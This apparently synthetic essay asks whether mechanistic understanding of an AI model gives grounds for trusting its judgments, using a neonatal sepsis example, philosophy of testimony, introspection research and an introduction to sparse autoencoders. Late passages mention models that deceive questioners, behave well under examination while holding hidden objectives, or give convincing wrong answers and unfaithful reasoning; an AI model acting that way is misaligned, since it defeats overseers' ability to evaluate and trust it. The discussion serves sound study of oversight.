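# Mechanistic Understanding of an AI Model as Grounds for Trusting Its Judgments

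## Three reasons to trust a judgment you cannot check

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal computations to explain what causes the network's behaviour. Researchers look for the parts of an AI model that produce a given answer. People hope to use this work, among other things, to decide when to believe a model's answers if nobody can check them directly.

That hope raises an older question in the theory of knowledge about when one person's judgment alone gives others a reason to believe it. Philosophers have mostly offered two answers. We may trust a judgment because its source resembles us and we already trust ourselves, or because the source has been right before. Inspecting a model seems to offer a third reason, that we can see how it reached the judgment. It is not obvious that this reason is separate from the other two, or how much trust it can justify.

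A doctor on a neonatal ward at night is caring for a preterm baby who looks much as he did yesterday. An AI model that reads the ward's monitors and notes diagnoses late-onset sepsis, an infection that can kill. A blood culture would help confirm or rule out the diagnosis, but the result will take a day or more, and if the model is right, the baby cannot wait that long. The doctor also cannot redo the model's calculation. Should she believe the diagnosis?

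The three grounds are reasons to believe the prediction, which is different from deciding how to act on it. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) uses a sepsis case like this one to show that doctors can accept the same prediction and still disagree about what to do. Some would give antibiotics at once, for safety's sake. Others would wait for symptoms, also for safety's sake, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may not be infected.

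### What the doctor is deciding

Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, defines epistemic trust in a way that needs only one change to cover machines. A person places epistemic trust in someone else when she treats the other's belief that P as evidence that P is true, and comes to believe P herself unless something defeats that evidence. Strong evidence against P would defeat it, as would a sign that the other person is incompetent on the topic.

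The change concerns the word "believes". Whether a model believes anything is disputed, and in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) doubt that present systems built on language models do. Bell observes in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that much of the vocabulary in this area is similarly anthropocentric. But the doctor can leave the question of belief open, because she only has to ask whether the word "sepsis" on her screen is evidence of sepsis.

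Having good reason to trust a judgment doesn't depend on liking its source. The doctor may find the software irritating and still have excellent reason to believe its output. Some philosophers include a feeling of confidence in their account of trust, but Fricker sets it aside as a psychological accompaniment.

Epistemic trust also differs from mere use. In Fricker's terms, a person relies on a fact when she acts in a way that will turn out well only if the fact holds, and she can do so without any evidence for it. Fricker's example is someone who flees a predator across a rickety bridge because the alternative is certain death. Similarly, a doctor might start antibiotics while thinking the diagnosis is probably false, because the drug is fairly safe and the infection is dangerous.

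We can also trust in the moral sense, as we do when someone gives us their word. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, makes the usual distinction that this kind of trust can be betrayed, whereas reliance can only be disappointed. On such accounts of trust, which she calls "thick", the only proper object of trust is an agent who can take responsibility. In Fricker's example of well-founded expectation without moral trust, I want the whole town to hear a secret, so I tell it to a known gossip and make him promise to keep it. I have every reason to expect him to break that promise.

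### Likeness

The argument from likeness starts from the fact that nobody can show that her own faculties are reliable without using them. Descartes tried to secure his clearest intuitions by proving that a good God exists, but his proof relied on those same intuitions. Zagzebski (2017) generalises the difficulty in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*. We can check one conscious state only against other conscious states, and their fit with the world is just as open to question. So everyone who has beliefs begins by trusting herself without proof. Zagzebski concludes that self-trust is more basic than reasons, since without it we would have no ground for thinking that what we call reasons point to the truth.

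In a 2001 book that Fricker examines closely, Richard Foley argued from trust in oneself to trust in other people. His argument rests on our having learned that other humans have broadly the same cognitive equipment as we do, and that their beliefs and ours come largely from the same social sources. If I trust my own faculties without proof, and I have learned that you are like me in these ways, I risk inconsistency by withholding trust from you.

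Zagzebski defends a similar view, which she restates in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014). She holds that another person's belief always gives me some reason to share it, and a stronger reason if that person formed it conscientiously. The reason is weak and other evidence may easily defeat it, but she thinks the starting point matters. She compares it to the difference between presuming people innocent and asking them to prove their innocence. On this view, if a nurse says the baby's colour is poor, the doctor has some reason to believe it before she knows anything about the nurse.

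Fricker thinks the argument fails, and she takes it apart by asking where it begins. It might begin from my belief that I am reliable. In that case it needs a bridging principle, roughly this:

> If I have properties F₁…Fₙ, and they explain why I am reliable, then anyone else who has F₁…Fₙ is very probably reliable too.

Fricker accepts the principle but objects that it does not justify trusting people in general. Shared human faculties may explain why nearly everyone is right about dull matters, such as whether there is a table in the room. But on questions worth asking someone about, reliability comes from training, care and experience, which vary greatly between people. A shared upbringing would at most justify trusting people who went to the same school. Most of the time, we do not reason from our own case when we trust others. A patient can trust her doctor because she knows he trained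 at an excellent medical school, even if she has no diagnostic ability of her own to compare with his.

The argument might instead start from the fact that I rely on myself, whatever I believe about my reliability, and add that we should treat like cases alike. Fricker rejects this principle. I have to rely on my own faculties, but I can choose whether to rely on yours. Someone who once had to run across a rotten bridge is not inconsistent if she refuses to stroll across the next one. Appealing to the equal respect we owe other people doesn't help either, because respect may be a reason to hear someone out but has no bearing on whether what they say is true.

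Fricker seems to have the stronger argument on a matter as difficult as neonatal sepsis. Zagzebski can fairly reply that she claimed only a weak reason, but a weak reason gives a doctor little support. It is doubtful that even this weak reason applies to a model. Zagzebski extends the presumption to those who share my faculties, by which she means virtually all other humans, and Foley's two facts are also about humans. A neural network has no human body or childhood, although a medical model does share some of our origins, since it learns from notes and labels that doctors wrote. But it may not process that material as we do, and the bridging principle requires a match in whatever *explains* the reliability. The doctor cannot tell from the outside whether the model meets that requirement.

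None of this counts against the model. A thermometer is nothing like a nurse's hand, and it measures fever better. But the doctor can't trust the model's judgment by default, so she has to look for evidence elsewhere.

### Track record

One obvious reason to trust a judgment you cannot check is that the model has performed well in the past. People trust most instruments for this reason, and philosophers have developed a version of the argument for systems whose workings nobody can follow.

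Such systems are opaque. By the standard definition, which Schmidt and Blatt quote from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to come to know them all. Boge, working with Paul Grünke, added a further level, *fundamental* opacity, at which no one can. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a running algorithm halted at an arbitrary point. No human could account for its current state, reconstruct the earlier states or predict the later ones, because we can't remember enough or calculate fast enough.

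Their answer is to leave the opacity alone. *Computational reliabilism*, which Durán first developed with Nico Formanek for computer simulations, holds that a belief has justification if it results from a reliable computational process, meaning one that tends to yield truths and not falsehoods. The idea descends from Alvin Goldman's reliabilism about human belief. In a probabilistic version, let T be the event that the system's next set of results is trustworthy. Then

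P(T | a reliable process produced the earlier results) > P(T | an unreliable process got them right by luck).

The inequality is modest. It explains why reliability is worth having, and gives no indication of how much of it is enough.

To find out whether a system is reliable, Durán and Jongsma take over four indicators from the earlier work:

- *Verification and validation*: comparing the system's answers with known solutions and with experimental data. For the sepsis model that would include comparing its past diagnoses with what the cultures later showed.
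- *Robustness analysis*: finding out whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of how somebody built it.
- *A history of implementations*, successful and unsuccessful.
- *Expert knowledge*, on which Durán and Jongsma put particular weight in medicine.

Most of this concerns the system's performance and the people around it, and little concerns its inner workings. Durán and Jongsma's position on those workings is less settled than their title suggests. They object to "interpretable predictors", secondary programs that display the variables at work in an opaque one, because these programs are opaque too, so the doubt just moves from one program to the other. A few pages later they add transparency to the list of indicators and call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. They leave open how the two should work together.

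Schmidt and Blatt accept the general approach but think it needs repair. First, they argue that the process which has to be reliable includes the person reading the output. In their example, a rescue robot's display labels an object "door, 100%". A developer who knows the system's limits reads that with caution, while a novice takes it as beyond doubt, so the same output can be part of a reliable process for one and an unreliable process for the other. Second, they consider being right more often than wrong a bare minimum and argue that the standard should rise with the stakes. If little depends on whether the bank opens on Saturday, remembering that it usually does is good enough, but if missing the deposit would be a disaster, one should check. By that standard, a sepsis model has to be very reliable. Since a doctor on a night shift cannot check this herself, Schmidt and Blatt want independent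 certifiers to do it for her, with access to a description of the system's main design choices and likely sources of error.

Koskinen's deeper objection is that computational reliabilism conflates trust with reliance, though she grants that it describes well how scientists use opaque models. She argues that scientists constantly depend on work they cannot recheck, and that this is acceptable because they have thick trust in colleagues who will answer for what they did. Instruments used to fit this account because somebody understood them and could vouch for them, just as a person who crosses a bridge is really trusting the engineers. Nobody can vouch for an essentially opaque model in this way. A classifier's operation may involve morally significant choices that no human made or can take informed responsibility for.

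Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that human minds are opaque as well. A scientist who sorts images by eye cannot guarantee that nothing irrelevant influenced her, so if opacity ruled out trust, nobody could trust any scientist. Koskinen's defence is that scientists can publicly provide whatever others need to evaluate a conclusion. Peters answers that if this includes a true account of everything that went on in the scientist's head, no scientist can provide it, and if it does not, opacity does not rule out trust. In addition to a good record, he asks developers for explanations that are sufficiently faithful to what the model does.

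Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, says that reliability is what matters. His counterexample to Koskinen is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. He holds that scientists can rely on an opaque system if someone has compellingly and empirically established its reliability for the context at hand, and if the testers deserve trust. Philosophers have similarly debated whether a sound inductive basis is enough for trusting unexplainable AI. Baron thinks it is, Fan disagrees, and Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

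Ortmann seems right for the doctor's purposes. Accountability for the diagnosis is a serious matter, but an output can be excellent evidence even if nobody is accountable for it.

A track record is only a rate over past cases, and the doctor has to judge one baby's case. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for advising on cancer treatment, differed between a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen. So the doctor needs some reason to think that tonight's case belongs with those the model got right, and the rate doesn't provide one. Reading the output more carefully may not help, because generative models in particular make errors that Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, describes as superficially plausible. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*,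 go further, arguing that when the stakes are high, a system's opacity undermines a doctor's knowledge, even though such systems are often very accurate.

### Looking inside

Peters has an example that shows what might be missing. A neuroradiologist diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan, and someone asks her to justify it. She points to the amyloid plaques in a particular region of the brain. She mentions her training on thousands of scans. She adds that her earlier classifications have been highly accurate. Her accuracy is a track record, and her training is the kind of evidence about a person that Fricker has in mind. The plaques are different, because they are what she based this diagnosis on. (How much a colleague's stated reasons are worth, and whether a model can offer anything comparable, is a question of its own.)

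To ask for the equivalent in a model, one needs a rough idea of what a model contains. A *neural network* is a very large collection of simple arithmetic units, usually arranged in layers. The input enters as numbers, which for the sepsis model would encode information such as temperature, heart rate and the words of the nursing notes. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, adds up the products, and passes on the result. In many designs, it first replaces any negative result with zero. The number a unit passes on for a particular input is its *activation*.

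A made-up example shows how simple the calculation is. Suppose a unit receives 2 for a raised heart rate and 1 for a low temperature, with weights of 0.5 and 0.8 and a fixed offset of −1. Its activation is (2 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.8) − 1 = 0.8. If a baby's readings are both normal, both inputs are 0, so the sum is −1 and the activation is 0. The unit is therefore active for this combination of signs and inactive when both are absent.

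Training, rather than an engineer, sets a neural network's weights. It adjusts them a little at a time so that the network's outputs move closer to the right answers on a great many examples. This makes the network opaque in an unusual way, because its developers can read every weight and activation but lack an account of what the numbers mean together.

Interpretability researchers try to give that account in terms of larger structures. A *feature* is a pattern of activations that stands for something, such as a place or a symptom. The pattern may involve many units, and a single unit may belong to many patterns. A *circuit* is a set of features and the connections through which they produce a behaviour. In the sepsis model, features for falling temperature and pauses in breathing might both strengthen a feature for infection, which would in turn raise the score for sepsis. Researchers look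 for such structures largely by intervention, which means changing an activation and observing what happens to the output.

Peters discusses two popular explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an output. They can do this without describing the computation in between, whereas a circuit is meant to be a piece of that computation.

A doctor might want to know the circuit because it can show whether the model's score adds to her own judgment. If the score for sepsis depended mainly on a feature for "a doctor has already ordered a blood culture", the model could still have a good record, since doctors order cultures for babies who seem ill to them. But if she sent off the culture herself an hour ago, the score largely reflects her own suspicion, and she should hardly count it as a second opinion. A score based on temperature and breathing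 could have given her new information.

Essential opacity means that no human being can know all the relevant elements of a computation, but someone could still know some of them and perhaps see how the judgment came about. The neuroradiologist doesn't know everything that happened in her own visual cortex either. Peters suggests that trust should come in degrees, depending on how much uncertainty remains about the basis of an output. If he is right, knowing part of a mechanism might support some trust, provided that part matters to the case at hand.

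Inspecting the circuit may therefore be a third ground for trust, but it may also reduce to the other two. The doctor will not trace the circuit herself, and the researchers who do presumably trust their tools because those tools have given correct results before. In that case, inspection may rest indirectly on a track record. And when people call a circuit sound medical reasoning, they may mean only that it resembles how a human doctor would reason, which would be the argument from likeness again.

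Even if mechanistic understanding is a distinct reason to trust a judgment, it may be a weak one. An account of a circuit can be wrong and still convince everyone who reads it. Or it can correctly describe one part of the network when this baby's sepsis score came from another part that nobody examined.

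## What knowing a colleague's reasons adds, and whether a model is comparable

Suppose the doctor asks a senior colleague to examine the baby, and the colleague also thinks he has sepsis. When the doctor asks why, the colleague points out that the baby's temperature has drifted down since midnight and that he has twice stopped breathing for several seconds. She adds that she has learned to worry when those two signs come together in babies this small.

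The doctor can use this answer in two ways. She can weigh the argument herself. She checks the temperature chart, finds the two pauses on the monitor, and concludes from what she knows of preterm babies that infection is likely. She then no longer needs to trust the colleague's judgment, since a student who pointed at the same chart would have helped her just as much. Or she can take the answer as a sample of how the colleague reasons. The colleague noticed the right things and didn't make too much of either one, so the doctor has some reason to rely on her judgment even where the doctor can't follow the reasoning, as with the colleague's remark about what she has learned to worry about.

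Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, named these two uses. In *direct argumentative justification*, a hearer gains good grounds for believing an argument's premises and for thinking that they strongly support the conclusion, and so has good grounds for believing the conclusion. In *indirect argumentative justification*, the hearer infers from the way a speaker argues that the speaker has expertise and is therefore probably right.

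Goldman was writing about a layperson who has to choose between two experts who disagree. The layperson cannot tell whether many of their statements are true, and Goldman calls such statements esoteric. But the layperson may notice that one expert answers every point her rival makes, while the rival never manages a rebuttal. Goldman thinks the layperson can treat this as evidence that she has greater expertise, because that would best explain it. The philosopher John Hardwig had called a layperson's reliance on experts blind, since the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that the layperson can still have his own reasons for thinking that the expert has good ones. He admits that this is delicate, since a quick, smooth answer may come from someone who has thought the objections through or from a well-coached witness.

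Only the indirect use gives the doctor a reason for epistemic trust. The direct use replaces trust with the doctor's own assessment, but rarely completely, because she may still have to take her colleague's word for what the colleague saw.

Similarly, if researchers could tell the doctor that a model's sepsis score came from the temperature and the pauses in breathing, she could check the chart, as she could if a student had pointed out those signs. That would be useful, but only for signs she can evaluate. A model might also pick up patterns that no doctor knows how to read, and for those she would need some indication that it handles evidence competently.

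### What a success rate leaves out

Suppose two consultants have seen the baby and both say it has sepsis. Each has recognised 90% of past infections and raised a false alarm for 10% of uninfected babies. The first relied on a blood test for C-reactive protein, which rises when the body is inflamed, and the second on the baby's colour and breathing.

Knowing this, the doctor can work out where the first consultant is likely to go wrong. The protein takes hours to rise, so someone who relies on it will tend to miss an infection that has only just begun. Her 90% is an average over early and late infections, so a "no" from her in the first few hours shouldn't be very reassuring.

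Then the laboratory calls to say that it mixed up two blood samples. The doctor should set aside the first consultant's verdict and keep the second's. If she had known only the consultants' success rates, she could not have told which verdict the mix-up affected, if either.

She also needs to know how much the two opinions are worth together. Goldman works this out with likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Write H for "the baby has sepsis", and X and Y for the first and second consultants' saying so. Then

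P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

The final factor, the second consultant's contribution, exceeds 1 only if she is more likely to agree with the first consultant when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If she simply read the first consultant's note and went along with it, the factor is 1 and her agreement adds nothing, however good her record. In Goldman's example, a guru's blind followers are right exactly as often as the guru.

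Suppose one in ten babies with these symptoms has sepsis. Given the records above, one consultant's verdict raises the probability to 50%. A second consultant's verdict raises it to 90% if her errors are independent of the first's. If she merely repeated the first verdict, the probability stays at 50%.

In principle, a detailed enough record could supply all of this. A hospital could break down the consultants' results by the age of the infection and count how often both are wrong at once. But nobody keeps records for every combination of circumstances, and laboratory mix-ups may be too rare to show up in them. Goldman suggests that track records may be a layperson's best evidence about experts, and he may well be right on an ordinary night, but reasons are most valuable on a night unlike those in the record.

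All this assumes that the first consultant actually relied on the blood test. Perhaps she made up her mind when she saw the baby's colour, and cited the test because doctors expect one another to cite tests. In that case the doctor will draw the wrong conclusion from the laboratory's call and will count two opinions as independent when they are not.

### Whether people know their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, gathered evidence that people are often wrong about what influenced them. In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone said it had not.

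In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to prompt particular answers later. For example, learning "ocean–moon" might make a student more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such prompts, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never cited them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

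Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a judgment don't observe what produced it. They consult a general theory about what would plausibly produce such a judgment, and they are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Another experiment supports this. Most readers of a harrowing scene from a novel thought that a passage about a baby's dirty crib had increased the scene's emotional impact, although the passage made no measurable difference. Readers whose copy lacked the passage, and who therefore couldn't have been reporting an experience of it, predicted almost exactly the same effect.

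In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested whether people would notice when asked to explain a choice they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. In some rounds, the experimenter handed them the photograph they had picked and asked for their reasons, but in three of these rounds he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once, and no more than 26% even when later reports of noticing something were included. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. People explained the choices they had not made with as much confidence and detail as their real ones. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde.

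These experiments show that sincere, fluent reasons can be false, but not how often a colleague's are. Nisbett and Wilson say they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they grant that their studies don't rule out accurate reports. Because the stockings were identical, shoppers also had no good reason to prefer any of them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) adds an objection of principle, that the position of the stockings was a cause of the shoppers' decision process and not part of it. A shopper could therefore be perfectly aware of how she deliberated without knowing what had influenced the deliberation.

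More recent evidence favours the colleague. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, that differed on nine attributes such as size or the quality of the plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be a perfect match. Other people, who saw all of a participant's choices and could earn money by guessing the weights, were less accurate than the participant. This suggests that participants relied at least partly on introspection. Their reports were less accurate about *how* they had combined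 the attributes, for instance whether they had used a short cut.

Diagnosing from signs that a doctor can name is probably more like choosing a home than choosing between identical stockings. But a diagnosis may also involve a quick impression of a sick baby, and a colleague's account of that part could be largely invented. The reasons she gives are decent but fallible evidence of what led her to the diagnosis.

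How much invented reasons matter depends on how the doctor uses them. If the colleague decided on a hunch and then cited the temperature chart, the chart still supports her diagnosis, and the doctor can check it. Invented reasons mislead the doctor when he or she uses them to judge the colleague's competence or to work out whether two opinions are independent.

### Equal opacity

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use psychological evidence of this kind to defend opaque algorithms. They argue that we accept human decisions even though people cannot see most of what produces their decisions and often make up explanations afterwards, and that algorithms do little worse, and in some respects better. On their view, people who object to algorithms for being opaque hold machines to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they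 overestimate how transparent humans are. They think a justification for an algorithm's decision should take the form that one person would offer another, and need not describe the tool's "architectural innards".

They describe this form using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three stances for explaining what a system does. One can explain the sepsis model's output from the *physical stance*, by the currents in a chip; from the *design stance*, by how the program works, including its circuits; or from the *intentional stance*, by treating the model as if it had beliefs and goals and acted sensibly on them. An intentional explanation would be that the model takes the baby to have sepsis because his temperature is falling. Zerilli argues in a later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, that an intentional explanation will often be enough if it tracks the system's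 behaviour, though some situations call for a deeper one. By his standard, the explanation should predict the system's outputs at least as accurately as people's explanations predict their own decisions.

If this is correct, the doctor has little need for mechanistic interpretability. But an explanation can predict a system's behaviour and still name the wrong cause, as Peters (2022) shows in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. He imagines a system that predicts which released prisoners will reoffend, using records in which age and ethnicity are correlated. An explanation program attributes a prediction to the prisoner's age, when the system in fact used his ethnicity. The explanation will predict the system's outputs fairly well as long as the correlation holds, but will fail for prisoners who don't fit it. The doctor with the mixed-up blood samples likewise needed to know what the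 verdict depended on, because something had changed.

Peters's main objection is that people who give a reason tend to bring their later decisions into line with it. They know they will face criticism if they don't, as a recruiter would for rejecting an applicant for lack of experience and then hiring someone with even less. Peters finds support in follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiment. When participants saw the same pairs of faces again, they tended to choose the face they had defended, not the one they had first picked. In a study of political opinions, false feedback shifted people's attitudes, and the shift was still there a week later, especially among those who had justified the opinion they never held. The explanation programs that Peters discusses have no such influence on the systems they describe, so a false explanation stays false until a programmer corrects it.

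This is a real difference between colleagues and such programs, but it is of limited help to the doctor. It makes the colleague more predictable from now on without revealing what produced tonight's diagnosis, and Peters accepts that giving a reason cannot change the past. Applying a bad rule consistently also doesn't make someone more likely to be right.

The contrast is less sharp for a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, because that text becomes part of its input and can affect what follows. But the text isn't necessarily a full account of how the model reached its answer. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which such models often failed to mention hints they had used. A model may also describe the schoolbook method of addition when it added the numbers in a very different way.

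Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that models and people are opaque in different ways, even if models are as transparent as people. The hidden processes in human minds evolved slowly and in similar environments, so they are much the same in everyone, and we have long experience of their effects. AI systems learn from very different data, serve different goals and change fast. A prejudiced official's biases will probably be familiar, but a model may discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for.

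Hill's argument explains why the doctor can accept that her colleague's answers are partly invented, since she knows roughly what misleads tired doctors. But it is an argument from likeness, with the limits Fricker found in such arguments. It gives the doctor a reason to be warier of the model, but hardly any further reason to trust her colleague.

Others defend the double standard. *AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) mentions Günther and Kasirzadeh as holding that higher standards for AI are appropriate. Part of their argument is that when a technical fault makes a machine go wrong, describing its beliefs and goals will not explain the failure, and somebody has to look at how it works. Walmsley's *AI and the Value of Transparency* likewise observes that people are happy to take the intentional or the design stance towards technology as long as it works correctly.

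This seems to me the most serious difficulty for the equal-opacity argument in the doctor's situation.

The doctor wants to know whether the model is functioning correctly on this baby, and an intentional explanation assumes that it is. Asking a colleague for her reasons involves the same assumption, so if she began to slur her words, the doctor would stop asking and call a neurologist. But people usually show some sign when they are not functioning correctly, whereas a model's faulty score looks just like a sound one.

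### Reasons and causes

A circuit is a design-stance description of what causes a judgment, and not every cause of a judgment is a reason for it. If the colleague says "sepsis" because she slept badly and is gloomy about everything, her bad night helps explain the verdict but gives nobody grounds to accept it. The position of the stockings was the same kind of cause. A falling temperature, by contrast, can both explain the verdict and support it.

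A circuit must meet three conditions to count as the model's reason. Suppose researchers find a feature that they label "falling temperature" and trace a connection from it to the sepsis score. First, the label must be right. If the feature actually responds to a type of thermometer that the ward keeps for its sickest babies, the explanation is false. Second, removing the feature must lower the score. Zerilli's test of tracking behaviour omits this causal condition, which is why the explanation by age could pass the test. Third, the feature must represent evidence of sepsis, such as a falling temperature, and not something like a bad night's sleep.

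A colleague also stops relying on a reason when she learns that the evidence for it is faulty. If a nurse mentions that the temperature probe had slipped off, she will stop counting the low reading. A model for which the temperature was a reason in this full sense would do the same when the notes recorded the slipped probe. Many useful devices can't make this kind of correction. A smoke alarm goes off when toast burns, but someone who knows how it works can take that into account. Similarly, a doctor who knew the circuit could discount the model's score herself when the probe had slipped.

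One could also require that the model *takes* the temperature to support the diagnosis and could defend it against objections. The doctor can leave that open, just as she left open whether the model believes anything. She needs to know what the score depended on to decide what the laboratory's call means for it, or whether it is independent of her own opinion. Whether philosophers would call what it depended on a reason matters less. Even a good reason may be of no use to her, as with the blood culture she ordered herself.

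### The surgeon's licence

Konrad and his colleagues object that attention to mechanism is misplaced, at least when deciding whether to deploy a system. Societies let surgeons operate without a theory of their cognition, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, professional registers, outcome monitoring, malpractice liability and the power to revoke a licence. Konrad and his colleagues accept that inspecting a model can provide evidence, but they use the term "open-box fallacy" for the further demand that such evidence should decide whether anyone may deploy it.

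They would authorise a model only for a specific use, and only if the arrangements around it have six properties. The authorisation must be limited to a domain. Someone independent must be able to check the outputs, and someone must monitor them after release. A named party must be accountable, the people affected must be able to contest decisions, and there must be a procedure for withdrawing the system. The decision to authorise depends on the weakest property, so excellent monitoring cannot make up for having no way to appeal.

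Ross draws a similar comparison with experts in general. A patient would need something like a specialist's training to follow her reasoning in full, but he can still reasonably defer to her. On Ross's view, people mostly want transparency as a stand-in for trustworthiness, and they may be able to do without transparency if they can establish trustworthiness by other means.

The objection holds for licensing, which settles whether a surgeon may practise. But a doctor on the ward has to decide whether to believe a particular diagnosis, and licensed colleagues often ask each other for their reasons. Regulators sometimes want reasons too. Konrad and colleagues say that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its guidance on decision-support software, asks whether a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.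 In Goldman's terms, the FDA is asking for direct justification.

Licensing also depends on reasons more than the comparison suggests. Examiners and supervisors listen to trainees explain themselves, and assess their reasoning on behalf of people who can't follow it. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge that examinations may test a surgeon's understanding of disease, but reply that the authorities license her performance, not her neural processes. That is true, but it shows only that nobody needs to inspect her neurons. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts, in which the certifiers vouch that a trainee has mastered the methods they consider fundamental.

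In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater and Simon Myers suggest probing AI systems' reasons much as we probe people's, continuously and not just before release. They point out that we cannot inspect one another's brains either, and that we cope with invented reasons by asking what someone would say if the facts were different and noticing when an answer contradicts an earlier one.

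Such questioning can expose a model whose answers are inconsistent. Passing it is weaker evidence of competence in a model than in a trainee, because a model, like the smooth witnesses Goldman was cautious about, can be convincing when it is wrong. Konrad and colleagues cite a finding that training on human feedback can make a model's wrong answers to complex questions more convincing to the people who evaluate them. Chater and Myers themselves warn that a capable system might pass every check of this kind and still be unreliable, or be trying to deceive its questioner.

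An examination also samples only a few of the problems that a surgeon will meet. Examiners can extrapolate because someone who handles the hard cases well can usually handle similar, easier ones. Models' abilities are more uneven. Konrad and colleagues describe a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many business tasks, but on one complex task those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. Konrad and colleagues infer that authorisation should be narrow. It also seems to follow that a good examination result is weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a surgeon, so more depends on monitoring. In medicine, monitoring is the weak point. A 2024 review of 692 AI devices that the FDA had approved found that the documents for only 62 of them (9.0%) included a prospective study for surveillance after release.

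Konrad and colleagues concede that if a model had deceptive objectives, inspection would plausibly be the most direct way to detect them, because such a model might behave well in every examination. They add that finding a problem inside a model does not fix the problem, since what a model represents and what it outputs can differ widely.

The comparison with colleagues therefore does not support the idea that a doctor must understand a mechanism before she can reasonably trust a judgment. She trusts people every night without that understanding. But when she asks a colleague for reasons, the answer is often roughly true, and it comes from someone whose typical mistakes she knows and whom others will hold accountable for it. There is much less reason to trust a model's explanation of itself. An accurate account of the circuit would not depend on that explanation, and it could be a more reliable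 guide to what the score was based on than a colleague's memory is to the colleague's reasons. To produce this account, researchers have to find the few features that mattered among the millions of numbers the model computed for this baby.

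## How researchers trace the computation behind an answer

Finding those features takes several steps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one of the fullest accounts of these steps in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. One of the cases in the second paper is medical, though simpler than the baby's.

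A language model such as Haiku splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. Each token has a long list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, and every layer of the network adds its output to those numbers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, so the beginning and end of a nursing note can jointly affect the answer. Between the attention layers are multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which are blocks of the weighted-sum units described earlier. They process the information at each token separately.

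Recording the activations is the easy step, since researchers only have to run the model on a text and save the numbers.

### From activations to features

The saved activations are hard to interpret because a single unit often responds to many unrelated things. This is probably because the network represents more concepts than it has units, so it has to spread each concept over many units. Researchers call this *superposition*, and because of it they look for patterns across units. A standard tool for this is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that they train on a large collection of saved activations.

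The autoencoder has two halves. An encoder E turns an activation h, here a whole list of numbers, into a list z that is several times longer. Each entry in z is the strength of one candidate feature, and most entries are zero. A decoder D then rebuilds h as well as it can from z alone. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard objective. Training minimises the average, over many activations, of

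‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z = E(h).

The term ‖h − D(z)‖² is the reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between each number in the original activation and the matching number in the rebuilt one. The error is large if the features miss something in the activation. The term ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths, and it grows when the autoencoder uses many features at once. Researchers choose the constant λ, which sets how much error they will accept to use fewer features.

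Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, 3 and 1, and the decoder has one feature for each. If λ is 0.1, the description with the lowest total gives the features strengths of 2.95 and 0.95. If λ is 2, it gives them strengths of 2 and 0, so the weaker feature is no longer part of the description.

The strength is 2 where the activation held a 3 because the penalty has a known flaw: it makes features look weaker than they are. Some newer versions avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features without penalizing their strength. Researchers also usually fix the length of each feature's pattern in the decoder. Otherwise the autoencoder could shrink all the strengths and enlarge the patterns to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making the description simpler.

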